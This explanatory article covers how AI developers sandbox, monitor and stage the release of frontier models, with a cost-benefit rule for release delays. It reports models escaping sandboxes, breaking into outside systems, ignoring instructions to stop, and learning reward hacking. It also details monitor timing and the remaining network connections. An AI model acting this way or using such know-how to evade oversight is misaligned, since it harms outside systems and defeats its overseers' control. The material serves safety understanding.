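# Sandboxed Development and Staged Release of Advanced AI Models

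## What are a development sandbox and a staged release?

A development sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an AI company trains and tests a model before outsiders can use it. Inside it, the model can run code and use other tools without reaching outside systems. In a staged release, the company makes a model available in steps, by version, user group, function or level of safeguards, and decides between steps whether to continue. Safeguards are measures, such as filters, access limits and refusal training (which teaches a model to decline harmful requests), that stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking unauthorised actions. Developers use sandboxes and staged releases mainly for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

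Development sandboxes and staged releases cover different parts of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides that life into three stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model enters the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

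### The life of a frontier model

Developing a frontier model begins with pretraining, in which a large cluster of computers adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing. At this stage the model predicts text but takes no actions, and only the staff who run the training can use it. It has not yet learned to refuse anything, so protection has to come from data centre security and limits on who can access the files. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* treats the weights as the sensitive asset to be protected.

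The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic procedure adjusts it towards the behaviour that scores well. A task might be to repair a faulty program, with points for each test the repaired program passes. Many of these tasks require tools such as a browser or a code environment. The sandbox becomes necessary at this stage because a frontier model starts to work as an agent, an AI model that uses such tools to carry out a task over many steps.

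Only researchers use the model at this stage, but they cannot watch most of what it does. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November document, gives the company's reasons for strict controls here. Training involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. Research set-ups can also be far larger than anything a customer gets. For example, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training. (Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend.) OpenAI therefore relies on isolation and monitoring during research and does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

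OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The documentation is based on the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity with a model is acceptably safe. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI describes its own as an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

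Evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, run during training and continue after it. At this stage, specialist test teams and sometimes outside partners also have access to the model. Testers often switch off some safeguards, because a filter that blocks a dangerous answer also hides the model's ability to give it. In the cyber evaluations that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed in July 2026, the models ran without the usual classifiers (automatic filters that judge requests and answers) or the usual monitoring for misuse. They kept their safety training, although Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions that lack it. The company ran the tests on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. In tests of this kind, isolation has to provide much of the protection that filters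 and monitoring provide after release.

Test results can change the rules for further work on a model. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that training and testing work on the still-unreleased model had to meet the company's strictest security requirements, and that a significant number of jobs stayed on hold until they did.

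Some outsiders also see a model at this point. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that began work inside the company in November 2026. Apollo's access covers some models that OpenAI has not released, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and assessors can receive source code, training data and intermediate versions of a model where their work needs them. The wider term for this is structured access, which means letting outsiders use or study a model through a controlled interface while the developer keeps the weights.

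A model that passes its review goes into internal deployment, which means use for real work inside the company that built it. This is a large step even though only employees use the model, because it leaves the sandbox. At OpenAI it can reach the live internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the company regards this as a major change in risk. Before the move, staff test the model's alignment and how easily monitors can read its behaviour. Afterwards, the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons run as in the public product, and monitors cover all use of frontier models. Employees who work with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, must by default also use a tool that judges potentially dangerous actions and hands them back to the user.

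The first customers use the model in a limited preview, which is open only to selected outside organisations. The developer knows who they are and can withdraw access from any of them. General release then opens the model to anyone with an account. This sharply increases the number and variety of users and tasks, and some users will try to make the model do harm. OpenAI runs further safety tests before general release, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and publishes the results in a "system card". After release, it also searches across accounts for people using the model for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

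Trusted access is a standing programme that gives vetted users abilities withheld from the public. OpenAI runs one for cyber defence, called Daybreak, and one for the life sciences, called Rosalind. A security specialist in Daybreak and an ordinary subscriber may therefore have different permissions indefinitely.

Some developers go a step further and release a model with open weights, which means they publish its numerical parameters. Anyone can then run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. The published model doesn't include the developer's filters, account checks and monitoring. It keeps its refusal training, but anyone who has the weights can train it away. The phrase "staged release" became familiar from OpenAI's open-weight release of its language model GPT-2. Over nine months in 2019, OpenAI published the model in four sizes, starting with the smallest, and looked for problems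 between releases. It could not reverse any of these releases. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can close a stage after opening it, and most staged releases of frontier models now depend on that.

The path from sandbox to public release has no fixed timetable, and not every model completes it. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Alerts from employees' earlier use of a model also inform the decision on whether to release it to the public.

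### A simple sandbox

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a small accounting program gives wrong totals. The agent reads the program, writes a correction, runs it, sees an error message and tries again. This happens on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, which holds a copy of the program and has no internet access. If the agent's code deletes every file, the researcher discards the machine and starts a fresh one. If the code tries to send the accounts to an outside address, the transfer fails.

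The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds and shares software for such tests, explains this arrangement in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. When the model generates a command to run code, a control program, also outside, sends the command into the sandbox. The sandbox confines the model's actions, and the weights never need to enter it.

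AISI sorts isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model may use and whether it may run code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping its virtual machine into the computer that runs it. Network isolation restricts its contact with other systems, including the internet. The accounting agent has loose tooling isolation, since it can run any code, but very strict network isolation. A test of web research needs either looser network isolation or an offline environment, which is a sandbox with stored or simulated web content in place of the live internet.

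A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. Unlike a development sandbox, it need not isolate anything technically.

### Three dangers and the measures against them

Containing a model requires guarding against three dangers, and a measure that works well against one can be useless against another.

An unauthorised action is something the model does with its tools that nobody permitted. It can happen without a malicious user and can be quite small. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that in one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form although its instructions told it to stop before submission. A sandbox is the most direct protection, because it would have kept the form from leaving the test environment.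 Alignment training makes such actions less likely, and monitoring catches some of those that still occur.

People as well as software can steal a model's weights. The weights are files, and a thief who copies them has the model without the developer's filters. The developer can't recall the copy, so the theft amounts to an unintended open-weights release. Protecting the weights means controlling where the files are stored, who can read them and how much data can leave the building. Network isolation also helps, and OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* recommends separating AI systems from untrusted networks so that attackers have fewer ways in. But a sandbox is designed to contain the model and does little to stop a dishonest employee with a password. A model might also send confidential data out itself, which would be both theft and unauthorised action, and OpenAI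 monitors for this during internal deployment. After release, someone can also train a copy on the model's answers without access to the weights, which is called distillation.

Staged release is most effective against misuse by people who have access to the model. Someone who asks for help with a dangerous pathogen needs only the text of the answer, and isolating the model's code environment doesn't change that text. Refusal training, classifiers, checks on users' identities and later investigation of accounts all address this danger.

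| Measure | Unauthorised actions by the model | Theft of the weights | Misuse by people with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with network limits | Main protection in training and testing | Partial | Very little |
| Monitoring | Detects actions and can halt them | Partial | Finds patterns, often after the event |
| Alignment and refusal training | Makes them less likely | None against human thieves | Blocks many requests |
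| Control of weight files and staff access | Little | Main protection | None |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Partial | None | Main protection after release |
| Limited preview and trusted access | None during training | Little, though fewer users can copy answers | Strong, if the vetting is good |

The bottom row matters for judging the events of 2026. In July, OpenAI models under test got out of their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Business Standard. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model that did most of it was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. No release decision, however careful, would have applied to that model. Conversely, even a perfect sandbox during training does not stop a customer from misusing the finished product a year later.

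### The position in December 2026

Both companies have tightened confinement since the summer. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after its monitors found that a research model had gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. It now trains frontier models offline, in an environment of stored web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company will keep training this way until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". In October, Anthropic announced restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations, which it will keep until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

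*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have put on sale.

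## Why keep a model from the public while it is being developed?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Four arguments support this kind of decision: a model in development may not have finished safety training, its developer doesn't yet know what it can do, nobody can recall published weights, and a delay lets defenders repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. These arguments justify delays of very different lengths, and some no longer apply once the model is complete.

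### Unfinished training and unknown abilities

A model still in training is usually more dangerous than the version customers eventually get. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July, OpenAI tested the safeguards its public products carried at the time and believes they would have prevented the incident. OpenAI also simulated the conditions of that evaluation with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards. In 56% of those tests, the model tried to reach surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI warns that this rate does not describe normal use, and its judgement about the July incident rests on its own tests of its own product. Both results suggest that safeguards prevent much of this behaviour, and that a model without them should be kept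 away from the public and outside systems.

Few people would dispute this, but it only justifies a short delay, until the developer has finished the safety training and switched the safeguards on.

A developer can take weeks to determine how dangerous a model's abilities are. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) raised the possibility on 7 August that Astra had critical cyber abilities, but OpenAI did not conclude that the model met the threshold until 1 September, more than three weeks later. Given suitable tools, Astra could find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended software and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human direction. Releasing it in early August would have given customers that ability before anyone had measured it.

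More testing tells developers more about what a model can do, but never everything. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that some dangerous abilities may appear only after release, when other people train the model further or connect it to new tools. It also notes that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its launch, despite thorough testing. A developer who waits for certainty will therefore never release a model, and at some point developers learn very little from another month in the sandbox.

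### The containment problem

Researchers were thinking about how to test systems of unknown ability well before such systems existed. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across many kinds of task. They wanted a container that would let researchers test an AGI safely and trust the results, even if they did not fully understand the system. Trustworthy results matter because if a system can alter its own test records, its developers will draw the wrong conclusions about it, even if it never reaches the internet.

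Babcock and colleagues' main example was a system trained to get the highest possible score in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs in games of this kind that let them skip levels or take control of the game's code. A capable system would have no reason to treat these bugs as off limits, since to the system they are part of the world. It might also exploit flaws in the computer running the game if that raised the score further, even though nobody had given it a hostile goal. Babcock and colleagues expected a wide range of systems, though not all, to develop similar subgoals under test, such as passing the test, controlling the test environment or gaining influence outside it. This makes the problem circular because, as they wrote, "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves."

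Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted a container to block every communication channel that the developers had not intended, not just the internet connection, and to keep log files out of the system's control. They also wanted tripwires, which are automatic checks that halt a run and alert staff when something looks wrong. Researchers should be able to repeat a run exactly, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards and keep simultaneous experiments from exchanging information.

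Earlier writing, including Yampolskiy's own, had mostly dealt with superintelligent systems, which would far exceed human ability. One concern was that such a system might talk its keepers into releasing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had played the AI in role-playing experiments and persuaded people to let him out, although they had money at stake. One proposed answer was to let the system communicate only by answering a few multiple-choice questions. That would make persuasion very hard, but it would also make the system nearly useless and difficult to study.

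Babcock and colleagues called such measures "heavy" and thought that competing AI projects would not adopt them. They called a measure "light" if it was about as much of a burden as using a software library, and "medium" if it noticeably slowed the system or its development. As far as they knew, nobody had worked out which of the light and medium measures were most effective. They thought the work was worthwhile because the first human-level systems would probably be buggy research prototypes, and several imperfect layers of ordinary security could do a lot to contain them. If one layer had a flaw, another might hold, and an alarm between them would give staff time to shut the system down. Secure software also takes years to mature, which was a reason to start early.

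A 2016 paper on AI containment considered only light containment necessary for the research of the day, or likely to be adopted. It doubted that light measures would be enough for systems that had shown they could improve themselves. Containment has since become more burdensome. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and reported that stronger isolation had greatly burdened and delayed its research. These measures count as medium containment on the 2016 paper's scale. Companies in fierce competition have now adopted that level, though OpenAI did so only after a serious incident.

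### Releases that nobody can reverse

Containment makes testing safer, but developers still have to decide when to release a tested model. A developer who withholds an open-weight model by mistake can publish it later, but can't take back a model whose weights are already public. When more testing is likely to change the decision, it is therefore worth accepting some drawbacks of waiting.

Safety training offers little protection if outsiders can modify the model. CFG cites experiments in which researchers removed a model's safety training with a few harmful examples, for as little as $200. The experiments used older models, so the cost today may differ. OpenAI generally favours wide access, but even its *How we think about safety and alignment* advises developers to consider how a malicious party could feasibly modify a model before they share its weights.

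The argument is much weaker for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw it. But a customer who has already used the model to build an attack tool will still have the tool. Withholding a model works only if the developer also keeps the weights secure. CFG notes that a dangerous model already exists inside the company before anyone decides on its release, and that Meta's LLaMA model got out unintentionally.

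This kind of caution has led to at least one false alarm. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls OpenAI's earlier worry about releasing the weights of GPT-2 misplaced. He is probably right about GPT-2, which was a weak model by later standards. But a false alarm in 2019 is poor evidence about a model that can break into well-protected systems, and the mistake delayed a research release by only a few months.

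### Time for defenders

A model that finds security flaws is useful both to people who repair software and to people who attack it. If both groups get it on the same day, attackers have an advantage for a while, because they can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to write a repair, test it and persuade everyone to install it. Giving defenders the model first can shorten or remove that period of advantage.

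Tests on an unreleased model can provide part of this head start. During one evaluation, Astra found two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the maintainers before the model's release. Limiting access at first can extend the head start. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI first restricted Astra to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities, and compares this with Anthropic's earlier restricted release of its Mythos model.

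Keeping a model secret does not by itself fix any flaws. If defenders cannot use the model during the delay, the public benefits only from the flaws that the developer's own staff find and report. This is a reason to give defenders a limited preview rather than withhold the model from everyone, and it no longer applies once defenders have installed their fixes or attackers have obtained a comparable model elsewhere.

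Early access also suits software better than biology. A company can repair a program in days or weeks, but protecting a population against a new pathogen takes longer. In *Our principles*, Altman asks for countermeasures that work against any pathogen. A few months of early access might help researchers start on them, but would hardly be enough to finish them.

### A simple rule for deciding on a delay

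Whether a particular delay is worthwhile depends on how much danger it removes and what people lose by waiting. A simple rule puts the two together. Holding a model back for T months pays when

(p0 − pT) × L > B × T

Here p0 is the chance of serious harm if the developer releases the model now, and pT is the chance if it waits T months. L is the loss from that harm, and B is the benefit people forgo each month the release is delayed. The left side is the expected loss that the delay prevents, and the right side is the total benefit forgone during the delay.

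In a hypothetical case, a delay lowers the chance of serious harm from 2% to 0.5%, the harm would cost $20 billion, and each month of waiting costs $100 million. The reduction of 1.5 percentage points is worth $300 million, which justifies a delay of up to three months.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. All of its figures are illustrative.

| Input changed | Expected loss prevented | Longest delay that pays |
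|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | 3 months |
| Risk without delay is 4% instead of 2% | $700 million | 7 months |
| Risk after delay is 1.5% instead of 0.5% | $100 million | 1 month |
| Loss is $2 billion instead of $20 billion | $30 million | About 9 days |
| Loss is $200 billion instead of $20 billion | $3 billion | 30 months |
| Monthly benefit is $50 million instead of $100 million | $300 million | 6 months |
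| Monthly benefit is $1 billion instead of $100 million | $300 million | About 9 days |

The rule compares one particular delay with no delay at all, so a delay can satisfy it and still be too long. Suppose that in the first example most of the improvement comes early, with the risk falling by 1 percentage point in the first month, 0.4 in the second and 0.1 in the third. Those reductions are worth $200 million, $80 million and $20 million, while each month of delay costs $100 million. Waiting three months only breaks even, but releasing after one month leaves a net gain of $100 million. Before each further month, a developer should ask whether the expected reduction in risk is worth more than that month's delay would cost.

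The probabilities are the hardest inputs to estimate. Serious harm from a frontier model is rare, so there is no long record to calculate a rate from, and tests measure what a model can do rather than how likely it is to harm someone. Small errors matter because the rule uses the difference between two small probabilities. If p0 could be anywhere from 1% to 4% and pT anywhere from 0.5% to 1%, the longest justified delay in the example ranges from zero to seven months.

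The probabilities also depend on what the developer does with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If a company waits three months and changes nothing, pT may be no lower than p0. Anthropic, by contrast, worked on security during a delay. It put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That count doesn't measure how serious the issues were or how far the risk fell.

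The loss is uncertain because it could be anything from a costly clean-up to damage that no sum of money would repair. Most of it may also fall on people who have no part in the decision. A company that counts only its own losses will release too early. The monthly benefit is easier to see but hard to define. It includes the value to users as well as the company's revenue, and a delay only postpones some of that value. If users can turn to a rival's comparable model, both the monthly benefit and the protection that the delay gives are smaller.

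The formula's inputs are too uncertain to give a reliable release date, so it is more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people who agree on how bad each outcome would be can still reach opposite conclusions if one expects the risk to fall during the delay and the other doesn't.

### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI has long argued that keeping a model from the public may not make it any safer. It favours iterative deployment, which means releasing successively more capable models and applying the lessons from their use to the next ones. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI's primary statement of this position, argues that because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, a company planning in isolation will prepare for the wrong problems, and that real use helps it correct its plans. A gradual transition also gives the public and governments time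 to experience the technology, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes are relatively low. OpenAI wanted to avoid "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which a very powerful system is released before anyone has practised for it.

*How we think about safety and alignment*, which Fortune covered in March 2025, ties the case for withholding a model to how AI progresses. If AGI arrives in a sudden leap, today's models are mainly an opportunity to practise extreme caution. If AGI is one point in a series of steadily better systems, developers can best prepare for the next system by learning from the current one. OpenAI holds the second view and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

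This is a serious challenge to the case for delay, which assumes that pT is lower than p0. While a model stays in the laboratory, its successors keep improving. If the company releases one of them instead, the public faces a larger jump in ability with less experience of the earlier steps, and no determined outsider has tested the safeguards. The risk could then be higher after the wait than before it, and delay would not be worthwhile even if it had no other drawbacks.

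The argument also has a political side, because a long secret build-up leaves the most powerful models in the hands of a few companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that Altman told the news outlet he understood the view that one laboratory should hold dangerous AI and share out the gains, but called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off".

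The best recent evidence for learning from use comes from inside OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

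This shows that real work can expose failures that tests miss. It is much weaker evidence for releasing a model to the public, because the users were employees, and the company was watching and could stop the experiment at any time. OpenAI concludes that developers should combine testing with limited, monitored deployment.

Altman's latest statements still support iterative deployment but add more conditions. In *Our principles*, from April 2026, he writes that society has to contend with each successive level of capability and needs time to do so. He also writes that iterative deployment isn't OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company may at some point have to trade some user empowerment for more resilience. On 18 November, after the summer's incidents, he still maintained that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全*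 (2026), a Chinese news report. At the same event he called for more caution and said it would be very bad if companies treated the next four years like the last four, as TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports.

### Learning needs survivable errors

The main objection to iterative deployment is that people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it, notice it and can correct it before it happens again. The mistakes of early chatbots met these conditions. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft was embarrassed but could change the product. A model that helps someone release a pathogen, or that attacks many critical systems at once, may do its worst damage the first time, before anyone can learn from it.

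Altman accepts part of this. In his Politico interview, he said the world should accept some bad things, such as hacks and scams, in return for AI's benefits, but not the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control. OpenAI made a similar allowance in 2023, when it wrote that it would change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted. But a developer may not know which kind of error it is about to make. Astra's abilities were uncertain for weeks, and somebody had to decide how to treat the model in the meantime.

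Lessons from one model may also fail to carry over to the next, because a new kind of failure can appear suddenly even when progress is steady on average. Earlier OpenAI models usually stopped when they met a restriction and returned to the user, while the company's long-running model often kept trying. The existing tests were not ready for this change, despite years of experience with the earlier behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in a 2025 statement that insights from older models are useful but not definitive for future ones.

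Another objection to iterative deployment is that it shortens the time it is supposed to give people to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI to an oil company that brings a climate disaster forward while publishing a reassuring statement about it. OpenAI answers that alignment research and social adjustment go faster when people have actual models to work with. Both effects could be real, and which is larger probably depends on whether a release mostly helps safety researchers or mostly encourages competitors to hurry. However, keeping a model private doesn't stop its developer from using it to build the next one.

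Much of the remaining dispute concerns the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued that the company's 2025 statement favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He also accused the company of rewriting its history, and the record gives him some support. The 2025 statement attributes the caution over GPT-2 to the old belief in a sudden leap, while Altman wrote in a 2026 essay that the same episode led OpenAI to iterative deployment. GPT-2's staged release let OpenAI learn from use before releasing the largest version.

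OpenAI has since moved closer to its critics on the burden of proof. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, it proposed requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

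## How is a sandbox for training and testing run?

During reinforcement learning, a frontier model attempts an enormous number of tasks, and each attempt follows roughly the same steps. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that broke after an update to software it depends on, and needs to read the update's documentation on the web. The agent works inside the sandbox and receives stored copies of the web pages it asks for. Monitors review its activity, an automatic test scores the repair, and the developer deletes the environment before the next attempt.

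### One task from start to finish

Researchers choose something they want the model to be able to do and build a task around it, with a starting situation, a set of tools and a way to grade the result. Members of the team behind OpenAI's ChatGPT agent describe this method in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*. They give the model the tools without teaching it when to use each one, then "lock it in a room, and it experiments", says team member Casey Chu. They need to grade only the final result, so nobody has to record demonstrations of every click, and OpenAI can train agents on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once.

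At this scale, rare accidents become likely. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a gap in the sandbox in each attempt, there is about a 63% chance that at least one agent will find it in a million attempts. If using the gap also improves the score, training makes the model more likely to use it again. A sandbox that seems safe in a few hundred trial runs can therefore fail in training.

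The agent's command to run the broken program goes through the control program outside the sandbox. In AISI's toolkit, nothing happens inside the sandbox unless the control program starts it, so testers have one place to allow or refuse actions. But the control program is vulnerable to attack because it handles text the model wrote. AISI thinks agents may try to attack it this way in future, and is considering defences. OpenAI requires stronger isolation for software that a model's output could compromise.

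The agent's code runs inside several layers of isolation. OpenAI uses a sandbox to limit the agent's privileges, a virtual machine to separate its work from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter to cut the cluster of computers off from the internet. Code that breaks out of the virtual machine should still be unable to reach the internet. Each virtual machine uses memory and takes time to start, which adds up when a developer runs hundreds of thousands of them.

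When the agent looks up the documentation, its browser opens a copy that OpenAI stored earlier. Engadget reports that the agent keeps the browser, computer-use tools and code environment it needs for the task but can communicate only with authorised agents. This offline environment protects outside websites from the agent, but somebody has to collect the pages, index them and replace those that go out of date. If nobody stored the page that explains the update, the agent has to do the task without it.

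Monitors track the agent's actions while it works and report any worrying ones to people. At the end, an automatic test checks whether the program runs correctly, and the developer stores the score and the activity log where the agent can't change them. The developer then deletes the virtual machine so that files from one attempt can't help or mislead the next agent.

The score also needs checking, because in training it shapes the model's later behaviour. A model can score well without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic found training environments that may have taught its models that finding loopholes or avoiding restrictions earns rewards. It linked some of the models' unauthorised actions in tests to this, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*. Anthropic is removing or repairing these environments. Isolation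 does not solve this problem, because a model in a well-sealed sandbox can still learn to look for ways round its limits if the score is badly designed.

### OpenAI's security rules

Until the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered its riskiest work. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI announced new protocols for its research environments, which it says should prevent it from losing control of its models during training.

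OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any computing job that runs code written by a model. It has put more barriers between higher-risk jobs and the internet, designed so that one compromised job or supporting service cannot by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. It has also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that a person or program holds even when not using them, and is automating security tests in which its own models continuously attack the boundaries.

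The network rule relies on barriers that fail independently. If two barriers each fail against one attack in a hundred and their failures are unrelated, both will fail against only one attack in ten thousand. But if both rely on the same login service, a flaw in that service could defeat them together, and the second barrier would add very little protection. OpenAI has therefore also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Cutting standing privileges also limits the damage, because an agent that takes over a program gains only the permissions the program has at that moment, but staff and programs then have to request permissions they used to have automatically.

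The strictest of these requirements apply to Astra and to all cyber-related work. OpenAI handled each job individually and moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. That order makes sense, since researchers need to study a model to decide whether other work on it can continue.

In September, a model found a way out of the offline environment that OpenAI was using for frontier training but did not announce until October, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026). OpenAI used the pause that followed to strengthen the surrounding barriers. An offline environment keeps a model off the internet only if the network beneath it is properly closed.

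OpenAI tests that network by red-teaming, which means attacking its own defences to find weaknesses. Teams of agents running on its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents that should be off limits. The company has reserved substantial computing power to continue these tests. Using its strongest models is sensible because the barriers have to hold against models of similar ability, and human testers might miss flaws that such a model would find. The tests provide less assurance about future models, because OpenAI accepts that more powerful ones may discover weaknesses that nobody knows about, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

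### Alerts and emergency stops

OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Since 7 August, it has also monitored every other use of Astra with tools. Automatic checks that need little compute examine everything the model produces and refer possible problems to more thorough checks that need more. These look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

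OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at the highest priority. If these teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they haven't proved that the model did something wrong.

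If both steps took the full 30 minutes, an agent could keep working for an hour after the first sign of trouble. A fast agent can do a lot in that time. OpenAI has been quicker at least once. In September its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes of a model reaching the internet, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

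By November, OpenAI had automated some of these decisions. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work now stops without waiting for staff, 日本時事新聞 reports. For other cases, OpenAI built a system called Control Room, which can stop further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, the control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so individual research teams don't have to build their own off switches. This removes a likely weak point, because a team in a hurry might build its switch badly or not at all. However, the 35 seconds count from the order, and most of the possible delay comes before it, while people decide what an alert means.

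### Why developers keep some connections

Frontier developers rarely air-gap a sandbox, because people and programs outside it need to reach it to do their work. An air gap is a complete physical separation between a computer system and every outside network.

OpenAI reduced the connections to its training systems after July but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Staff use metrics to see whether a run is working, logs to see what the models did, and authentication to check who is logging in. Several of these connections are there for security. Cutting the link that carries logs to the monitoring team would make the sandbox harder to leave, but nobody outside would notice an agent trying. The sandbox also needs a way to receive security updates. TechCentral.ie reports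 that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible at present because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

A model could also escape the sandbox through any service it can still reach. OpenAI's red-teaming agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, and the company has since patched software and tightened its network limits.

Researchers also need access to the training environments, and each change they make can open a new gap. In September, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained on X that commenters kept asking why the company didn't just disconnect its models. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), he answered that training runs need many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers are constantly building, changing and testing the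 environments.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October 2026 that a full air gap would in effect require research teams to move into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere, as UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* reports. He called this a huge overhead and doubted that the security gain would justify it for a company acting alone. An air gap would put a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals had to accept one too. Adler gave no figure for the overhead, so this is his judgement of its size.

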